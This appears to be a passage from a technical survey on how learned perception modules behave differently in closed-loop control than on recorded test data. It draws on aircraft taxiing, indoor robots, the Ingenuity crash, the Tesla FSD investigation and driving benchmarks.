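The total variation distance between the survey and operation is 1 in both cases, but the share of wrong readings rises by 12.5 points with the marking and falls by 25 points with the flipped sign. The distance is 1 because the aircraft end up at single points, 0 m or 2 m with the marking and 0 m with the flipped sign, and an even survey gives single points zero probability. Random pushes of typically 5 cm would spread the positions a little, but the distance with the marking would still be about 0.85.

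The average error rates in testing and in operation can agree and still be misleading. If the flights start where good tracking would leave them, with the same 0.5 m spread, 2.3% of them start in the band and never get out. The long-run error rate is then 2.3%, the same as in the test images. About one flight in 44 has wrong readings throughout and the others have none, whereas a reader of the test report might expect every flight to have a wrong reading about every 44 steps.

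### Retraining moves the states

One remedy is to retrain the network on images recorded in operation. Aircraft that the marking has captured sit at 2 m, so the new images come from there. Suppose retraining corrects every reading within half a metre of the marking. The new network then makes no errors on the operational images from the old system.

In closed loop, the captured aircraft now move towards the centreline until they are less than 1.5 m from it. There the network still mistakes the marking for the centreline, so the controller steers them back out. At 1.5 m the readings become correct again and the controller steers them in. The aircraft therefore stay between about 1.35 and 1.55 m from the centreline, with wrong readings on roughly three steps out of four. The same 37.5% of runs are captured as before, at an offset that rarely occurred in the recorded data.

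A second round, with images from the new resting place and the same half-metre reach, corrects all readings down to the edge of the band. Errors remain between 2.5 and 3 m, but they only slow the aircraft as it passes. The table gives each network's share of wrong readings, measured in three ways.

| Network | Images from good tracking | Even survey over ±4 m | Closed loop, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
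| Original (marking) | 2.3% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Sign flipped | 2.3% | 25% | 0% |
| Retrained once | 2.1% | 12.5% | about 27% |
| Retrained twice | under 0.001% | 6.25% | 0% |

This circularity is general. Dean and colleagues warn that if engineers collect data with one controller and use it to build another, the result is "a distribution shift in the observations", and a guarantee based on the old data has to allow for it. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, describe the same problem for calibration, which means adjusting a module's outputs until its error rate on recorded data is acceptable. They consider a robot that avoids obstacles using a detector. If engineers calibrate the detector on the states the robot visits, the robot acts on the adjusted outputs, visits other states, and is outside the data again, "thus invalidating the statistical assurance". Dixit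 and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. (Their own calibration avoids it by covering the worst state in each room.)

Changing only the planner can make a robot visit states that differ more from those used to calibrate its perception module. Dixit and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot crossing rooms with chairs, and calibrated its detector to miss obstacles at a rate of at most 15%, averaged over rooms and a fixed set of positions. They then multiplied the planner's weight on the remaining distance to the goal by ten. The share of trials with a missed obstacle rose from 54% to 64%. The KL divergence between the visited states and the calibration states, a measure of mismatch with no upper limit, rose from 2.09 to 2.72.

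The 10-point rise could be partly chance, since the test used about 100 rooms. The gap between 15% and 54% isn't all due to the shift, because a trial counts as a failure if the robot misses an obstacle at any moment, while the calibration averages over positions. Collisions fell from 14% to 2% of trials, so the planner that encountered more perception errors was safer in this test.

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* gives a formula for the size of the shift when errors are small. If a fraction $\Phi$ of any deviation survives each step, and the network's error displaces the machine by a small amount $b$ per step, the state settles about $b/(1-\Phi)$ away from where it should be. With the taxiing gain of 0.1, $\Phi$ is 0.9, so an error that pushes the aircraft 1 cm per step moves its resting point by 10 cm. The analysis is local, so it does not cover cases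 where a marking 2 m away captures the aircraft.

The shift can also reinforce itself within a single run. Dean and colleagues tested three ways of estimating position from images, including a neural network in the driving simulator CARLA. In all three, the error stayed within a limit that grew with distance from the training data. Standard controllers, which did not account for this, drove the system away from that data, so the estimates got worse and the control loop failed.

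A controller that searches for the best action may favour actions that look best only because of an error. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, warns that such a controller can "exploit" inaccuracies in what it has learned. For example, if a detector misses a chair, a planner that looks for the shortest free path may choose one that goes through the chair.

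### The imitation-learning bounds

The theory of this difference is most developed in imitation learning, where a learner trains on the states an expert visited and then runs on the states it visits itself. The expert's states correspond to the test set.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the run's length. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the expert's states. Let every step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps. Then

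$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states the expert would have been in, so the chance that it makes any mistake during the run is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake, it may be in a state the expert never visited, where nothing limits its error, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss at each of up to $T$ steps. Multiplying the two gives a bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ on the expected extra loss. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, this bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

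The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite a program that predicts a sequence one output at a time. Given the correct previous output, it is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. When it must use its own previous output, one mistake leads to the next. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 outputs.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. Then it controls the machine itself, the expert labels each state it reached with the correct action, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. This repeats for a number of rounds, much like the two rounds of retraining in the taxiing example. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

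$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

$\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any single policy of the chosen type could have had on the states from all $N$ rounds, $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert recovers within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to $T$. If the expert can't recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

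Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart from a 25 by 19 pixel image, in a racing game on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps by a human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, at one lap of training per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its data contained no view from right in front of one. DAgger fixed this, but a stuck character fills the new data with copies of one situation, a complication for any system that can come to rest. Letting the expert play part of the time in the early rounds slightly increased the distance travelled, from 2,980 to 3,030 units, and Ross and colleagues suggest that the more varied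 data may be the reason.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three regimes to explain when the squared growth occurs. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data brings $\varepsilon$ to zero and there is no error to amplify. In the hard regime, some error is unavoidable and the learner reaches states the expert never visits, so only further access to the expert prevents $T^2\varepsilon$ growth.

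The Goldilocks regime lies between these two. Error is still unavoidable, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so no state is more than $C$ times as common for the learner as for the expert. The extra cost is then at most the smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. With $C = 5$, $u = 1$, 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the first is 0.5 and the second is 10.

The ratio $C$ also bounds perception error directly. If no state is more than $C$ times as common in operation as in the test set, then $E_{\text{op}} \le C\,E_{\text{test}}$. For the side marking, $C$ is very large, because only about six in 100,000 images from good tracking lie within 10 cm of the marking, while 37.5% of the aircraft whose starting positions were spread evenly end up there.

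When $C$ is moderate, one can in principle correct for the shift by giving more weight to recorded states that are common in operation. Spencer and colleagues point to a "chicken-or-egg problem", because the weights depend on the states the new policy visits, and the new policy depends on the weights. Given a simulator, one solution is to train a separate policy for each time step, in order. When training reaches step 10, the policies for steps 1 to 9 are already fixed, so the distribution of states at step 10 is fixed too.

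### Continuous actions and stability

These bounds count wrong actions, which suits a game with a few buttons but not steering, where the angle almost never exactly matches the expert's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, with continuous actions, the error in operation can exceed the error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the machine is stable on its own, so that disturbances die out, and the expert is smooth and deterministic.

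In the taxiing model, a network with a small test error can still make the offset grow exponentially. Suppose every test image comes from within 1 mm of the centreline, and the network outputs $-x$ instead of $x$. Its error on the test set is never more than 2 mm. In operation, however, the offset grows by a tenth at each step, so 1 mm becomes more than 1 m after 73 steps. Test data this close to the line give a good estimate of the reading's value but almost no information about its slope.

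Simchowitz and colleagues' proof relies on a similar lack of information. They construct two machines, each with its own expert, whose demonstrations don't reveal which machine the learner has. Each expert stabilises its own machine and destabilises the other, so any learner of a simple type that imitates well will destabilise one of the machines. The result covers only policies that are smooth, have no memory and use at most simple randomness, and it no longer applies if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the machine may be unstable on its own, no method that learns only from the expert's usual runs avoids the exponential growth in error.

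Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices prevent errors from compounding exponentially. One is action chunking, in which the policy computes several actions from one observation and the robot carries them out before it looks again. This works if the machine is stable by itself, as robot arms with a built-in position controller are. A taxiing aircraft isn't, because its offset from the centerline never shrinks without steering.

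The other practice only requires that the expert keep the machine stable. Someone adds random disturbances while the expert drives, and records how the expert corrects them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds with the expert, as in DAgger, aren't necessary in theory. In the taxiing example, if the pilot let the aircraft wander with a standard deviation of 1 m instead of 0.5 m, the share of images from the band would rise from 2.3% to about 16%. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* describes the opposite situation, an "Identifiability Trap", in which a controller holds the machine so close to its target that the network has too little variety to learn from.

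It is less clear how much compounding errors matter for real policies. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked errors from individual states of imitation policies and found that clearly stable states were uncommon. Where the rate of error growth could be determined, errors commonly grew. The rate depended strongly on the state and on the number of steps tracked, so no single rate describes a policy.

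Other experiments suggest that compounding errors play a smaller part. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that policies choosing one action at a time from an old observation did as well as chunking on 90 simulated tasks. Both methods reduce compounding, but old observations also predicted the human demonstrators' actions better than current ones did. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), measures against compounding errors only modestly changed how many actions a policy should carry out before taking a new observation. Compounding had a significant effect only with the smallest data set, of 100 demonstrations.

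The feedback gain also affects how often a robot fails. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) derives a bound on the failure probability that depends on the validation loss multiplied by an amplification factor from the low-level controller. Two robots with the same validation loss can therefore fail at different rates, and a designer who compares gains by validation loss alone may choose the wrong one.

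### What carries over to perception modules

These results apply to perception if the expert is the controller with perfect perception, $g(x)$, and the learner is the same controller using the network's estimate, $g(\hat x)$. Images from good centreline tracking then roughly represent the expert's states. The quadratic bound still holds if $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of these states in which the estimate changes the action. But the total cost can't exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$. For 100 steps, $\varepsilon$ must be under 1%, and the rate for the side marking is 2.3%. For an hour of driving with one decision a second, it must be under 0.03%.

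The argument still fails if only errors above some tolerance count. Smaller errors also move the machine, so it isn't in exactly the expert's states before its first large mistake. The results for continuous actions fit better because they deal with small errors and with the slope of the reading.

The aircraft recovers well from a single wrong reading in the band. That reading moves it 0.2 m away from where a correct one would have put it. If all later readings are correct, the difference shrinks by a tenth at each step, so its sum over the rest of the run is at most 2 m, however long the run is. So $u$ is small, and nearly all the damage comes from the error recurring.

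DAgger is easier to apply to perception than to driving. In driving, an expert has to judge what to do in situations that someone else steered into, often without the feel of the controls. Labelling images for a perception module requires only the true state, which a simulator always has and which motion capture or precise satellite positioning can supply on a test site. The label for an image taken at 2 m is 2 m, whichever controller brought the aircraft there. However, collecting the images means running a control loop that may be unsafe, so simulators or a safety driver are preferable in practice.

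Action chunking transfers poorly to this case. It limits how often small errors enter the feedback loop, but a plan based on one wrong reading still steers the aircraft to the marking. An aircraft that starts 5 m out would have to follow a single plan for 16 steps, or 80 m of runway, to cross the band without taking a reading inside it.

Seo's analysis assumes that errors are independent from one step to the next, but state-dependent perception error violates this assumption. Also, if glare washes out the image, no amount of training data can bring the error to zero, because the image no longer determines the offset.

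All of these guarantees assume that operation resembles the training runs in everything except the policy. But a perception module is also affected by changes in $w$, such as the light and the weather, which no controller causes. Rounds of DAgger at noon can free every aircraft from the marking, and the module can still give a different set of wrong readings at dusk.

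## Measured failures in aircraft taxiing and robot navigation

The side marking that captures an aircraft 2 m from the centreline is an invented example. Researchers have looked for real cases mostly in TaxiNet, the network whose estimates steer the taxiing aircraft. They have traced its failures to particular offsets, headings, times of day and places on the runway, which shows that its error depends on the aircraft's state and surroundings. Showing that feedback holds the aircraft in a bad state also requires a run in which the aircraft stays there because of the network's estimates.

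### Four thousand runs along one runway

Boeing built TaxiNet for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and required it to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. Boeing gave the network to Fremont and colleagues but did not tell the university members of the team which images it was trained on, so they had no hints about where to look for weaknesses. The team ran more than 4,000 simulations in the flight simulator X-Plane. Each run began at a random time between 6 am and 6 pm, with the aircraft up to 8 m to either side of the centreline, up to 30° off the runway's direction and anywhere along a 2,000 m stretch. A well-steered aircraft could reach the centreline from any of these starts within the ten seconds allowed.

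TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. In the other 36% or so, the aircraft stayed on the runway but didn't settle near the centreline. If the loop has a spurious equilibrium 3 m from the centreline, this group includes the runs that end there, along with runs that weave from side to side and runs that approach the centreline too slowly. Fremont and colleagues scored each run only by the margin by which it met or missed the requirement, which doesn't distinguish these three kinds of run.

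They then plotted the scores against the starting conditions. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light, and nearly always succeeded in the late morning. At 8 am the aircraft did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under a clear sky. The cause of the afternoon result was the aircraft's own shadow, which is much fainter under clouds. When they switched shadows off in a test, the effect disappeared. Glare from a bright scene couldn't explain the result, because TaxiNet did very well at noon.

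Performance was similar along the runway except for runs that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m. There the typical run missed the requirement by about 30 m, which put the aircraft far off the runway. Another runway crosses at about 1,450 m, and neither the centreline nor the edge markings are clear in the images from the crossing.

Dim light and the sun's position don't depend on the steering, so these failures show only that the error depends on the surroundings. Feedback probably plays a larger part at the crossing. An aircraft that rolled straight across the short gap in the markings would soon have clear ones in view again, but the wrong readings steer it off the runway first, and it can't recover because there is no centreline there to find. Unlike a system that settles at a resting point, the aircraft drives away from its target.

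Every failing run that the team repeated with the true position succeeded, so wrong readings were necessary for the failures. But the test doesn't show whether the aircraft failed because of errors at its starting point or because of errors in places where those earlier errors had taken it. One could separate the two by giving the controller the true position for the first ten seconds and the network's estimate afterwards. If the aircraft then stayed on the line, the errors around the start would be the cause.

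### Retraining TaxiNet

The team also trained new versions of the network. Most of the training images came from the same simulator and the same ranges of conditions as the test runs, with one image per set of conditions. These images cover a wide range of starting states but do not follow the loop through the states it visits.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
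|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, half of it from 1,200–1,600 m | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random set, then 20% more of the same | 85% | not reported |
| Random set, then 20% from typical failures | 82% | not reported |
| Random set, then 20% from the crossing | 73% | not reported |

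The broad survey made performance uniform across times of day and cloud types, but it didn't fix the problem at the crossing. Taking half the images from that part of the runway improved performance there, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres. Because the total number of images stayed the same, the rest of the runway had fewer, and performance there fell.

For the last three rows, the team added images to the training set of the network from the second row and continued training it. Images from the crossing lowered the success rate by nine points, while the same number of ordinary images raised it by three. Fremont and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps an image without clear markings hardly determines the offset, so the network learned from labels it couldn't predict and lost accuracy elsewhere. This can't be the whole explanation, because the "typical failures"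 also came mostly from around the crossing and did much less damage. Each row also seems to describe a single trained network, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance in training.

### Working backwards from the runway's edge

Random runs show where failures are common but can miss failures that start from only a few states. Chakraborty and Bansal instead computed the set of all starting states from which the aircraft ends up 10 m or more from the centreline. They found this set, called the backward reachable tube, by working backwards from the failure.

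In the one-number model from the earlier examples, suppose the reading has the wrong sign everywhere beyond 1 m, so that the offset there grows by a tenth at each step. An aircraft at 10 m has failed. An aircraft at 9.09 m or more will fail within one step, because $1.1 \times 9.09$ is 10. The boundary is 8.26 m for failure within two steps, 7.51 m for three and 1.49 m for 20. Going back 25 steps, the tube covers everything beyond 1 m. The calculation doesn't require simulating a complete run, because it only uses where each state leads next.

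For the aircraft, let $l(x) = 10 - |p|$ be the distance left to the runway's edge, and let $V_k(x)$ be the smallest value of that distance over the next $k$ steps. Then

$$V_0(x) = l(x), \qquad V_{k+1}(x) = \min\big(l(x),\; V_k(x_{\text{next}})\big)$$

The tube consists of the states where $V_k$ is zero or less. Chakraborty and Bansal solved the continuous-time version of this, a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman variational inequality. They used a grid of 101 values each for the offset, the heading and the position along a 150 m stretch of runway, or about a million states. At a fixed time of day, the image depends only on the state, so they could render one image per grid point, pass it through the network and the steering law, and use the resulting action for every run that passes through that state. The analysis took about 6.5 hours. They estimate that simulating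 a run from every grid point would have taken about 67 days.

The result is approximate because the method interpolates between grid points spaced 1.5 m apart along the runway and 22 cm apart across it. It also depends on how realistic the simulator's images are.

Some starting states fail even with perfect perception, because an aircraft close to the edge with its nose turned outwards can't turn back in time. With the network in the loop, more starting states fail, mainly near the two edges. A map of the network's error over the same offsets and headings looks very similar to the map of these failures. The set of failing states is symmetric with perfect perception, but with the network it is larger on the right. The camera is on the right wing, so it captures more of the runway when the aircraft is left of the centreline than when it is equally far to the right, and the network locates the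 aircraft better.

Chakraborty and Bansal's version of the calculation finds only aircraft that leave the runway. In the example with the marking, a captured aircraft stays 2 m from the centreline and never gets closer than 8 m to the edge, so the method classifies it as safe. One could find such aircraft by computing the states from which an aircraft never comes within, say, 1.5 m of the centreline.

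### A real side marking

The failure set was unusually large for aircraft that started 110 m along the runway, to the right of the centreline and pointing outwards. When Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one of these states, the network mistook a side strip marking for the centreline, and the aircraft steered towards it and off the runway. They then covered the marking in the images with a patch of the runway's colour and repeated the run. The aircraft taxied successfully, so the marking had caused the failure.

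They also expected more failures at night, but at this place there were fewer, because at 9 pm the marking was too dark to mislead the network. An aircraft from the same starting state completed its task. To check this explanation, they blended the marking from the morning image into the night image at different strengths, and the network's error in the offset was smaller when the marking was fainter. But for aircraft that started 190 m along, near the left edge, the night-time failure set was larger, because the centreline was also hard to see.

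The marking comes closest to the mechanism in the worked example, since the controller steers towards a false target. But the published run doesn't show the aircraft settling there. The aircraft crosses the 10 m line, where the analysis counts it as lost, so it is unknown whether it would have settled further out.

A random search needed 145 simulations on average to hit this failure once, which takes about 15 minutes at roughly six seconds per run. It is harder to know when to stop and to recognize the failure. If each run has a one in 145 chance of hitting it, a tester who stops after 145 runs misses it 37% of the time. A tester who does hit it sees one strange run among many ordinary failures and has no reason to look at it closely. The computed failure set contains a whole region of starting states that lead to this failure, and that region stands out on a plot.

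### Errors that matter and errors that don't

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Bansal and Aryaman Gupta extended the analysis to five runways, at three times of day and under clear or overcast skies. A grid over so many conditions requires a lot of computation, so they trained a separate neural network for each runway to approximate the solution to the same equation.

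A later study found that the aircraft's evening shadow didn't significantly affect the controller and that clouds changed the failure set very little, whereas Fremont and colleagues had found strong effects of both. The two results can both be right because the later study used a different version of the network, which works on a shrunken, heavily averaged image in which clear and overcast scenes look much alike. It also counted only aircraft that left the runway, so a shadow that shifted the aircraft by 2 m would break the 1.5 m requirement without counting as a failure.

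One experiment compared two definitions of a bad state: one where the network's error exceeded a threshold, and one from which the aircraft would leave the runway. The two sets of states differed considerably at every threshold the researchers chose. The aircraft recovered from some states with large errors and taxied normally, perhaps because later readings were good enough for the controller to correct its course. It also left the runway from some states where the error was small. A single small error can send the aircraft towards states where the errors are larger, which an open-loop test doesn't detect.

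Disagreement between networks was not a reliable warning either. The researchers trained five copies of TaxiNet from different random starting weights and marked the states where their estimates diverged. All five confidently gave wrong estimates in some dangerous states, and they disagreed in some harmless states near the centre of the range.

Retraining on images from the failure set shrank that set by 20%. On a runway that was not in the new images, the average estimation error over 125 random runs fell by 10%, but some starting states that had been safe became unsafe. Runs there still failed where another runway joined from the right, as Fremont and colleagues' networks had at similar places. A monitor that switches to a fallback controller reduced the failure set more, from 25.75% to 14.83% of the states considered.

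None of these retraining experiments directly tests the circularity described in the previous section. A direct test would compare where the aircraft spent its time before and after retraining, and check whether the remaining errors had moved to the new states.

### Recent models of the same aircraft

Research on TaxiNet since 2025 has moved mostly from finding failures in a simulator to proving properties of simplified models. The quantities these models keep in their state determine how much of the trapping problem they can represent.

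Watson and colleagues divide the aircraft's offset from the centreline into five bands and its heading into three. This gives 15 states, plus an error state for aircraft more than 8 m from the centreline or 35° off course. The central band extends 1.6 m to each side, close to Boeing's requirement, and the next runs from 1.6 to 4.8 m. An aircraft that settles 2 m from the centreline would stay in that second band and never reach the error state. In the model, the capture appears as a long stay in one band, so an analyst would have to check for long stays explicitly.

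In the model that Akinwande and colleagues describe, the state consists only of offset and heading, so the position along the runway can vary from image to image at a fixed state. But the failures at the marking and the crossing both happen at particular places. In such a model, a misleading image is possible either at every step or at none. Allowing it at every step makes the aircraft look worse than it is, because it would meet the marking again and again, while allowing it at none leaves the marking out.

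In this model, as in the original 2021 setup, an image generator replaces the camera, and Akinwande and colleagues state that any guarantee holds for the generator, not for the camera. Even their smallest generator, with 50,000 parameters, reproduced unseen runway images more accurately than the 2021 network, which has 2.76 million. But a generator can have high mean accuracy over images and still put a painted strip in the wrong place.

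TaxiNet is also still used as a standard test problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that joins the 2021 image generator to the controller and takes four numbers as input, two for the state and two for variation in the image. Entrants have to determine whether the output stays within a given margin of a simpler linear model. This tests the verification software but reveals little about how the aircraft behaves in the loop.

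### An indoor robot without a map

Chakraborty and Bansal applied the same backward calculation to a wheeled robot that crosses an office towards a given point. The robot is given its exact position but no map. A network turns the camera image, the robot's speeds and the goal's position into a nearby waypoint, and a conventional planner steers the robot there. The images come from scans of real buildings.

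The state consists of the robot's two position coordinates, heading, forward speed and turning speed. The grid had about 24 million states, and the calculation took 6.5 days, nearly all spent rendering images and running the network. Simulating a run from every state would have taken an estimated 11,000 days. Chakraborty and Bansal computed the set of states from which the robot reaches the goal without a collision, and treated all others as unsafe. Unlike the runway definition, this one also counts stopping or circling without reaching the goal as a failure.

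Near a table corner or chair legs, the network placed the waypoint to one side of the obstacle, but not far enough, and the robot hit it. At such short range, the obstacle blocks much of the view. When the robot started further from the chairs, it reached the goal. The robot also tried to pass through gaps too narrow for its 20 cm radius. In a hallway, the network placed the waypoint inside one wall and the robot drove into it. When the researchers recoloured that wall to match another, the waypoint moved back to the floor. The robot also drove into a glass door through which the floor was visible.

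The failure set also included a recess beside the hallway from which the robot didn't escape, even when it faced the way out. In the simulated run, the robot turned into the wall to its right and crashed, rather than lingering as a system would in the kind of trap described earlier.

The evidence from the indoor robot mainly shows that perception errors depend on position. Some feedback occurs near furniture, where a slightly wrong waypoint brings the robot closer to a chair and the closer view leads to a worse waypoint. Every failure Chakraborty and Bansal describe ends in a collision, so the study gives no example of a robot held in place.

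### Ingenuity over bare sand

NASA's helicopter Ingenuity, which flew on Mars from 2021 to January 2024, navigated by tracking surface features with a camera that pointed straight down. NASA says it designed this method for flat ground with plenty of pebbles. By its 72nd and last flight, the helicopter was in a region of steep sand ripples with few features.

On its final flight, the Mars helicopter Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered, and began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. It was on the ground 13 seconds later with damaged rotor blades, according to IFLScience's *First Ever Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another Planet Carried Out by NASA*. Håvard Grip, its first pilot, said the root cause was poor navigation over bland terrain, possibly combined with steep slopes, as SpaceNews reported in December 2024. The navigation errors produced high horizontal speeds, according to the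 NASA statement quoted in NTD's *NASA Identifies Why Mars Helicopter 'Ingenuity' Crashed on Its Final Flight*.

This is the expected behavior of a feedback loop with a wrong speed estimate. Suppose the controller is meant to hold the helicopter at zero horizontal speed, and the estimate is the true speed plus an error, $\hat v = v + e$. The controller stops correcting when $\hat v = 0$, which happens at $v = -e$. If the navigation system reports a leftward drift of 1 m/s that doesn't exist, the controller makes the helicopter drift right at 1 m/s. This has the same form as the resting point at the side marking, with speed in place of offset.

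It's unclear whether Ingenuity settled at such a speed. The error may have changed too quickly during the descent, and there was no flight recorder to show it. NASA calls the lack of texture the most likely of several possible scenarios. The helicopter reached the ripples because people had planned that route, not because a controller reacted to bad estimates. The case therefore supports the claims that the error depends on place and that feedback actively turns it into motion, but not that feedback keeps a system where its perception is wrong. When NASA released these findings, engineers were still completing a detailed assessment to be published as a technical report, according to GPS Daily's *NASA performs first aircraft accident investigation on another world* (2024).

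### Driver assistance in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is camera-based driver-assistance software that a driver must supervise. On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating how well the software detects and handles reduced visibility, after reports of four crashes in such conditions, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered 2.4 million vehicles, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Aninda Chakraborty, 2026).

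On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, a required step before it can seek a recall. By then the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had updated its detection of poor visibility after a pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

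In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), NHTSA asked for more data on situations where poor visibility degrades the software and the driver gets no timely warning. No recall seems to have followed by early October.

The findings show that perception depends on light and air, and that the errors lasted long enough for the cars to crash. They don't show how the cars responded to the errors, so we can't tell whether feedback played a part. It could have done so in at least two ways. Good lane-keeping may have held the cameras in the glare, as it would for an aircraft taxiing towards a low sun. Or the cars may have sped up when they stopped detecting the vehicle ahead, as in Miao and colleagues' simulations of fog. Records of speed, steering and detections from the last ten seconds or so before each crash would show whether either happened.

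## How well tests on recorded data predict closed-loop driving

NHTSA's findings describe nine crashes, but there is no public open-loop score for Tesla's software to compare with them. Researchers have scored many other self-driving networks both on recorded data and in simulators where the networks do the driving, so those results can be compared.

Most of these networks are planners, which turn camera images directly into a path for the next few seconds. Some also output detected objects or a map, but the usual scores measure only the planned path or the driving, so a poor score can come from bad perception or a bad decision. Fewer studies isolate the perception module.

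### Two ways to score a planner

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla and colleagues, 2018) was the first large comparison, testing 45 driving models on recorded images and in the simulator CARLA. A model's prediction error on the recordings was only loosely related to how well it drove, and two models with the same error could drive very differently. Choosing the recordings and error measure more carefully strengthened the relation.

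The usual open-loop measure for a planner is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. A method with no perception does exceptionally well on this measure in nuScenes, a popular set of recorded drives, where about 75% of the scenarios are trivial straight driving (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *iPad*). *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from the 2023 nuPlan Challenge, where the best open-loop method did poorly in closed loop.

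NAVSIM, a newer benchmark built on real recordings, replaces the distance with a short simulation. The planner receives the images from one recorded moment and outputs a plan for the next 4 seconds. A simple model of a car then follows the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the benchmark computes the PDM score:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

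All five terms lie between 0 and 1. $NC$ stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for keeping enough time to a possible collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress along the route. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress but is otherwise perfect scores 0.92, and a plan that leaves the drivable area scores 0.

The PDM score is still an open-loop score, because the planner gets its images once and its errors never change them. A second version of NAVSIM has the planner make another plan from views that the benchmark rendered in advance near the human driver's position 4 seconds later.

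Bench2Drive tests planners in closed loop on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Traffic reacts to the car, and each new image is rendered from the car's current position. The driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 each for running a red light or driving too slowly. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 42 out of 100.

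### What eight pairs of scores can support

Wang and colleagues searched the published results for planners with scores on both benchmarks and found eight complete pairs. All numbers in the table are out of 100.

| Planner | PDM score (open loop) | Progress term alone | Driving score (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
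| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The PDM score and the driving score have a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.90. This measure is 1 if two scores put the planners in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The p-value is 0.002, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the strength of the correlation is much less certain. With eight planners, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.98.

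The planners also differ a lot in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The PDM score separates the weakest planner from the strongest two, but a developer is more likely to be choosing between planners of similar quality. Four planners in the table have PDM scores between 88 and 92, and the one with the highest PDM score ranks third of the four in closed loop. Wang and colleagues note that the same planner's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs with different random seeds, and that most published scores come from a single run.

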